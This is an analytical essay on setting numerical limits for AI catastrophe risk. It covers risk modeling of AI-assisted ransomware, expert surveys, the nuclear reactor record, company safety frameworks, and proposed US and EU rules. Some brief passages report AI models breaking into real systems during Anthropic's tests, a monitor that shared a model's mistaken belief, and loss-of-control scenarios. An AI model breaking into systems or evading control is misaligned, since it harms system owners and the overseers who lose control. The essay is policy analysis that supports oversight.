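A few years without a disaster can't show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year, so a developer held to such a limit has to estimate the risk another way. Engineers in older industries break an accident into steps and study the chance of each one. AI researchers have begun to do the same, and have made the most progress on cyberattacks.

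### Building an estimate for ransomware

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate AI risk. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a certain type of criminal attacking a certain type of victim, and list the steps from the first move to the harm. They estimate the yearly harm without AI by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. Then they ask experts how each of these figures would change if the attackers had an AI system that could pass a given test, and combine the answers.

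*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to nine kinds of attack. In one, gangs of about ten skilled criminals break into small businesses, copy their files, lock the originals and demand a ransom.

Gangs don't publish their failures, so Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts indirectly, in three ways. First, six people who each spend about five working days on an attempt could make six attempts a week. That seemed too many for a small gang to organize, so they halved it, which gives about 150 a year. Second, they used known successes per criminal and an assumed success rate of 10 percent to get 350 a year. Third, they estimated that a gang that needed one ransom a month to keep its members motivated would have to make 400 attempts a year, since only about 30 percent of successful break-ins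 lead to a payment. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

If there are 200 such gangs, which is another assumption, they carry out about 4,000 successful attacks a year. Uncertainty about attempts alone means the figure could be anywhere from 1,500 to 10,000, before including any effect of AI.

The estimated success rate is just as sensitive, because small errors about every step compound into a large error about the whole attack. A gang has to complete eleven steps, including breaking in, gaining administrator privileges, finding valuable files and getting them out. Two of the steps almost never fail. If the other nine were equally hard, each would have to succeed about 77 percent of the time to give an overall rate of 10 percent. If an AI system raised each of those nine to 85 percent, the overall rate would more than double, to 23 percent.

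Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate what AI adds, and nine agreed. The experts considered attackers whose AI could solve particular exercises from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For each part of the estimate, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. This one scenario required about 50 such judgments from each expert, and the experts revised their answers after discussing them. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each part from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated the process to produce a range for the total.

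The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the exercises got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. For the total risk that AI adds, the human estimate could be more than ten times the simulated one. If a regulator's limit fell between the two estimates, whether the AI system being assessed met the limit would depend on which estimate the regulator used.

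The remaining eight scenarios relied on simulated experts alone. AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to lower the risk in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges that left out the worst cases. All the estimates assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. They also describe the AI of October 2025, which is already out of date. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

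Cybercrime risk is easier to estimate than the risk of the harms that matter most here. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident reports, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never happened. There is no historical record for estimating the risk of a loss of control over AI.

### What remains unsolved

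Two reviews published in 2026 list the problems researchers would have to solve before such estimates could support a limit. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, think many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because analysts can model only a small share of the ways AI could do harm. A lower bound is useful for deciding which danger to tackle first, and it can show that a risk is above a limit. But a developer seeking permission would need to show that the risk is below the limit, which a lower bound cannot do.

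Adding more detail to each scenario doesn't solve this. A risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most risk models assume the quantities are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Workshop participants doubted that more complicated risk models were worth building with such poor data, since the extra detail can make a guess look precise.

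Safeguards can be connected in the same way. The monitor for Claude Mythos 5 would have shared the model's mistaken belief that real computers were simulated, so multiplying their failure rates would have made the pair look much safer than it was. Even the separate rates are hard to find. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many safeguards are too new to have a track record, and that a recent public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI systems from seven companies.

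Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers who report only the risk they add measure it against different baselines. Some use human performance, some an earlier state of the world, and others their own previous system or a competitor's. If the baseline moves, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. If a rule let each new system add a tenth to the risk from those already available, ten releases could follow the rule and still raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level.

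A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a world without advanced AI. But Jackson and colleagues expect data about that world to become scarce as criminals and everyone else start using AI in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers may then have to recruit people and measure how they perform with and without AI.

The hardest problem is checking the estimate. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no past AI catastrophes to compare an estimate with, and the estimate is meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the estimate instead. For example, a trial in which novices attempt a hacking task with AI can test one step of a scenario. Analysts can also build several risk models on different assumptions. If the models give different totals but all show that one safeguard helps more than another, a developer has good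 reason to choose that safeguard, but still doesn't know whether the risk is under the limit.

### Asking experts for the overall chance

Other researchers ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is, without breaking the estimate into steps. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, with answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

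Prominent individuals have often given higher estimates. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 percent, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

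Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of how severe the harm from various risks might be over five years, both if companies and governments carry on as they are and if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The severity scale covered physical harm, financial loss and damage to democracy, which required judging how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression. A limit that covers more than deaths would need the same kind of judgment.

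AI systems' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 systems, given the 2023 survey question, had a median answer of 10 percent, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. I wouldn't put much weight on that agreement, since the systems probably learned from much of the same text.

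These numbers are opinions about different outcomes over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. They still matter for setting a limit, because an estimate far from the limit doesn't have to be precise. Spread evenly over a century, a 5 percent risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times the 1 in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate how a regulator might divide a limit. At least half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent or higher. They could all be wrong, but a developer who says the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year can't claim that experts agree.

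### Reactor estimates and the meltdowns that followed

People who want numerical limits for AI often reply that nuclear engineers started from a similar position. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by the research organization SaferAI, says that early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and improve. The post gives no figures, so its claim needs checking against the operating record of reactors.

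The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale estimate of reactor accident risk, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Its analysts traced how failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

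The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years. At the rate estimated in 1975, about one of them should have melted down. Five large ones have: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, five times the 1975 estimate, and it excludes partial meltdowns at a few small, early reactors.

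This comparison is a little unfair because the study examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Large American power reactors have had one meltdown in nearly 5,000 years of operation. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per year of operation, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 22 percent. So the estimate may have been several times too low, or roughly right. That is respectable for a first attempt, especially compared with the estimate by NASA's managers of the chance of losing a space shuttle, which was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

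Such an estimate can also go wrong by treating linked failures as independent. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down because one tsunami knocked out the power they all needed for cooling. Three meltdowns would have been extremely unlikely if the reactors had failed independently.

Methods for estimating reactor risk have improved since 1975. Analysts now have decades of data on how equipment fails, and they treat fires, floods and earthquakes much more thoroughly. But operators often claim much lower risks today, and the record can't confirm them. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000 a year at 95 percent confidence, reactors would have to run for about 300,000 years in total without a meltdown. SaferAI is probably right that the industry learned where its reactors were weak by estimating risk, but it is much harder to show that the final number is accurate.

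American regulators never let that number replace their fixed engineering requirements. In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to make more use of probabilities, but only to complement those requirements. Safety systems must still work after any single component fails, and a large reactor needs a containment building even if its calculated risk is tiny. A calculation covers only the accidents somebody thought to include, but a strong building can also help in others. The containment at Three Mile Island kept almost all the radioactive material inside, while Chernobyl had no comparable building.

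*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds the same mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but argue that AI developers can't offer the guarantees that engineers can. Engineers can calculate what pressure a containment building will withstand because they designed it, while developers train an AI system without fully understanding the result. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems.

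In the meantime, a regulator could set fixed requirements for the things around an AI system that engineers understand. For example, it could require that computers used to test an AI's hacking skills have no physical connection to the internet. That rule would have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's tests in 2026 without anyone having to estimate their probability.

### Who has to prove what

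Some researchers therefore conclude that risk estimates should inform a decision but not determine it. Koessler and colleagues, for example, decided against making the limit an automatic rule. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that risk models exist to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty and needn't predict the future perfectly. A board or regulator would consider the estimate alongside test results, the state of the safeguards and the benefits of going ahead.

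Others draw the stricter conclusion that a developer shouldn't proceed unless it can show that its risk is below the limit. Touzet and colleagues describe one way to apply this, in which developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit before allowing the system's release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' own policies often have none.

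The two camps could accept the same risk estimates and still disagree about what should happen, because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a developer's best estimate is 1 in 100,000, with a plausible range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The developer can go ahead if the regulator has to show that the risk is too high, but must stop if the developer has to show that it is low enough.

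Anthropic was in nearly this position for months after it activated its third level of protections, when it could not show whether the risk was low or high.

There are good reasons to make developers prove that their systems are safe. They know the most about their systems and make money from them, while the people who would suffer in a catastrophe mostly have no say. Aviation and nuclear regulators already work this way. Developers also have more reason to study the risks if they can't release a product without showing it is safe. If regulators had to prove danger instead, a company could protect its product by not looking for any.

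But a company that has to prove safety has a motive to leave out inconvenient scenarios, since every omission lowers its risk estimate. Someone independent would have to choose the scenarios, or at least be free to add some. Jackson and colleagues recommend that no organization both provide services to a developer and audit that developer's work.

The more serious objection is that developers may be unable to meet the burden at all. Nobody knows how to show that the chance of losing control of a very capable AI system is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Requiring that proof would amount to a ban, and people who care about the benefits of AI can fairly say that legislators should debate a ban openly before imposing one through a technical standard. The requirement might also produce little except persuasive documents. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, which are structured arguments that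 a system is safe enough to deploy, can't rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence.

Scher and colleagues argue that such a system should not be built because nobody can prove it safe. I think they are right about the gravest harms, because an irreversible catastrophe can't be undone, while a regulator that wrongly stops a safe system can still allow it once there is better evidence.

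The case is weaker for ransomware. The losses are serious, but they are visible within months, and a regulator that has underestimated them can tighten its rules the following year. It can reasonably let an uncertain estimate inform its decision on ransomware and keep the stricter burden for engineered pandemics and loss of control. Even for those risks, it could require the top of the plausible range to be below the limit, rather than ask for a single trustworthy probability, and add fixed requirements for accidents that nobody has modeled.

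## Who sets the limit when developers compete

A regulator can hold developers to a limit only if it has the power to set one. Sweden's government has that power over roads because it runs the national roads and makes the traffic rules for everyone. Workplace regulators have it over employers, so a construction company can't legally undercut its competitors by leaving out guardrails. AI developers have mostly set their own limits, and each knows that its competitors might set looser ones.

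One developer's restraint does little to reduce the total risk. If five developers each ran a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and one brought its own risk to zero, the total would fall only from about 5 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. It would fall by less if that developer's customers moved to the other four.

### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say which severe risks they would count as intolerable. This is the closest thing developers have to a common rule. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, the companies also promised that in the most extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds. More companies had joined by February 2025.

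The promise is strict as worded, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The companies said they would take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, "as appropriate," but they faced no penalty for breaking any of these commitments.

Governments from 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings have since shifted their focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

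### What the companies wrote

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the research organization SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Meta got 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others got less than 10. No company stated a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its likelihood.

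OpenAI came closer than most developers to setting a limit on the severity of harm. The policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not specify what probability of such harm the company would accept. OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached its highest capability threshold without sufficient safeguards. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision.

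Google DeepMind linked its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe." It called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and acknowledged that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria." One of the leading developers therefore had no stated limit on the risk of losing control of its models.

Companies also disagreed about how large a harm had to be to count. xAI's policy at the time set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would have exceeded that threshold but fallen well short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition.

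There are reasons to make some allowance for the low scores. Three of the assessors, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, had helped write the framework that supplied the criteria. That framework starts from a stated risk tolerance, so the companies were partly judged against a standard they had never agreed to. The scores also measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues suggest another reason. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, perhaps because companies can borrow boards and audits from banking, while good methods for estimating AI risk don't exist yet.

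That excuse doesn't apply to seeking outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate, for which almost every company scored zero. Seeking guidance takes no new science, and the companies at Seoul had said they would do something close to it.

Some policies also tied a company's standards to those of its competitors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allowed them to judge their safeguards against what other developers were doing. Anthropic also cited competitive pressure when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that another company's model already posed might not count. If every developer may match the least strict one, a single company that lowers its standards can raise the risk from all of them without the others breaking their policies.

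A company that writes its own rules has little reason to publish how much risk it accepts. If it announces that it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, it will attract bad press, while a competitor that runs a higher risk and says nothing will not. Declaring an aim of zero risk is much safer for a company, since nobody can show that the company has missed it until there is a disaster. But a company that acted on the aim by delaying models would lose business to competitors that didn't.

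### Laws that define the harm but not the odds

Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harms to public health and safety. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs must set out how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of model capability, and explain why its method is appropriate. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

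The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains no number for acceptable risk, and each developer proposes its own risk tiers. But the EU's AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, and the European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the EU's AI Act.

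California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses much the same definition. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

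Because of the "single incident" condition, if a model contributed to a hundred separate attacks that each killed ten people, none of the attacks would meet the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 left this condition out.

All these figures describe the size of the harm. The state laws describe its likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material." A 1 in 10 chance is surely material, but whether 1 in 10,000 is could be disputed. Neither the two state laws nor the European code sets a full risk tolerance, which would specify both a severity and a probability.

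California's law may discourage companies from setting a limit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The state's lawyers could test a promise to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, but they would find it very hard to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". Aiming for zero carries almost no legal risk, because an aim isn't a promise about results. If a company did promise that there would be no catastrophe, the state could show that it had broken the promise only after a catastrophe had happened, when a $1 million fine would hardly matter.

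### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

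| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | The developer | Nobody |
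| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | The developer and private verifiers | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | A regulator, relying on private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government, through its own standards and evaluators | The commerce secretary |

Only the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has tried to define acceptable risk in general terms. Its original July text treats a developer's precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This resembles Google's 2018 pledge, which Koessler and colleagues called very vague, though Google said the benefits should "substantially" outweigh the risks.

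A test like this can permit a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $200 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented). The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent, and at 2 percent a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within 35 years. If the benefits doubled, the test would permit twice the risk. British nuclear regulators avoid this by weighing costs and benefits only when the risk is below a fixed upper limit. The test also contradicts the Swedish rule that designers must never exchange life for other benefits, so a regulator with a zero aim could not adopt the test without changing what the aim means.

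Under the July text, the largest developers would each hire a licensed private organization, called a verifier, to assess their precautions. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods for the Commerce Department to approve. The department could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. That would give verifiers a reason to be careful, but they could still use different standards, and a developer would prefer the verifier with the easier one.

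The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new rules on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind it targeted. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

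The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI, the federal center that tests advanced models, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. That would limit capability rather than risk, but the same limit could apply to every developer. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

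### Fifty deaths and an imminent risk

Anthropic has drafted a bill too. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed the draft was real and called its proposals sensible.

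Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that the bill would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Nelson made the same complaint about the owner who planned for two injuries. The objection is only partly fair. The figure of 50 is the threshold for the government to use one particular power. It doesn't make 49 deaths acceptable, any more than a law that defines mass murder makes a single murder legal. But the critics are right to be uneasy when a company proposes the conditions under which a government may overrule it.

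The word "imminent" will probably matter more than the number. For months, Anthropic could not show whether its models could help amateurs make biological weapons. A government that had to prove an imminent risk could hardly have acted then, however many deaths were at stake. The July FRONTIER Act had the same weakness. It allowed emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. A final order expired after 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a new finding, and the secretary had to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Licensing under the MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, which could not release a model until the regulator approved it.

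### Who should choose

The argument for letting regulators set the limit is that the people at risk have some say over them. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A developer keeps the profits from a risky model while everyone shares the danger, so even an honest developer will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

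Regulators can also bind every company in their territory. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted the law to require them at every company. If only careful companies accept monitors, the companies that most need them will have none.

Developers, however, have information that regulators lack. Only Anthropic could have searched its 481 million records for models that had broken into real systems. Regulators also have limited staff. When OpenAI proposed a federal system of evaluations in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirements would have real force only if CAISI could keep up with every new release. But the institute also noted that there are only about five leading developers,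 and it thought that government evaluators, with so few to examine, might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them estimate the risk, but not to let them decide how much is acceptable. An engineer who knows how often a filter fails has no special insight into how many lives are worth risking for a faster cure. Britain separates these tasks in nuclear power, where the regulator publishes the limits and the operators calculate their own risk. The tasks are never fully separate, because whoever chooses the assumptions can change the estimate, as NASA's managers did. A regulator that sets the limit therefore needs to see the developer's evidence, whether through evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, or through verifiers with a right to unredacted records, as in the July FRONTIER Act.

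Regulators also have interests of their own, because governments want the economic growth and military strength that AI may bring. A government that thinks it is in a race with another country faces much the same temptation as a competing company. An American limit wouldn't bind a developer in China. This is why campaigners for a prohibition want an international agreement, and a numerical limit shared between countries would need one too.

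Within one country, though, a government could pursue an aim of zero much as Sweden does. It could lower the permitted risk for all developers at once, so that complying put none of them at a disadvantage to a domestic competitor. It would also find it hard to avoid tolerating some level of risk, because once a licensing authority had approved a dozen models, companies could estimate how much remaining risk it accepted.

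### Agreeing on a limit without breaking the law

Developers could agree on a shared limit themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

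The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since competitors who say similar things in public usually haven't broken the law. An explicit agreement would carry more legal risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the danger of competition itself as a defense. Developers who agreed to delay their models until the risk fell below 1 in 10,000 would be making a similar argument.

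There are good reasons not to give developers a general exemption from antitrust law. Companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could also slow down to keep prices high, or choose a safety standard that newcomers can't afford to meet. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress has passed a law with a narrower exception, for companies that share information about cyber threats. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the federal draft of June 2026 would extend that law. But sharing warnings about an attack is very different from agreeing when to stop building models.

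A joint declaration that no AI catastrophe is acceptable would probably be safe under antitrust law, because it doesn't commit any developer to withholding a product. A shared risk tolerance with a duty to stop would work better because it limits what companies can sell, but that limit also makes it legally riskier. Each developer can still adopt a tolerance on its own, and competitors can lobby together for a law that binds them all. If a regulator set the limit, developers wouldn't need an agreement with one another or an antitrust exemption to make one.
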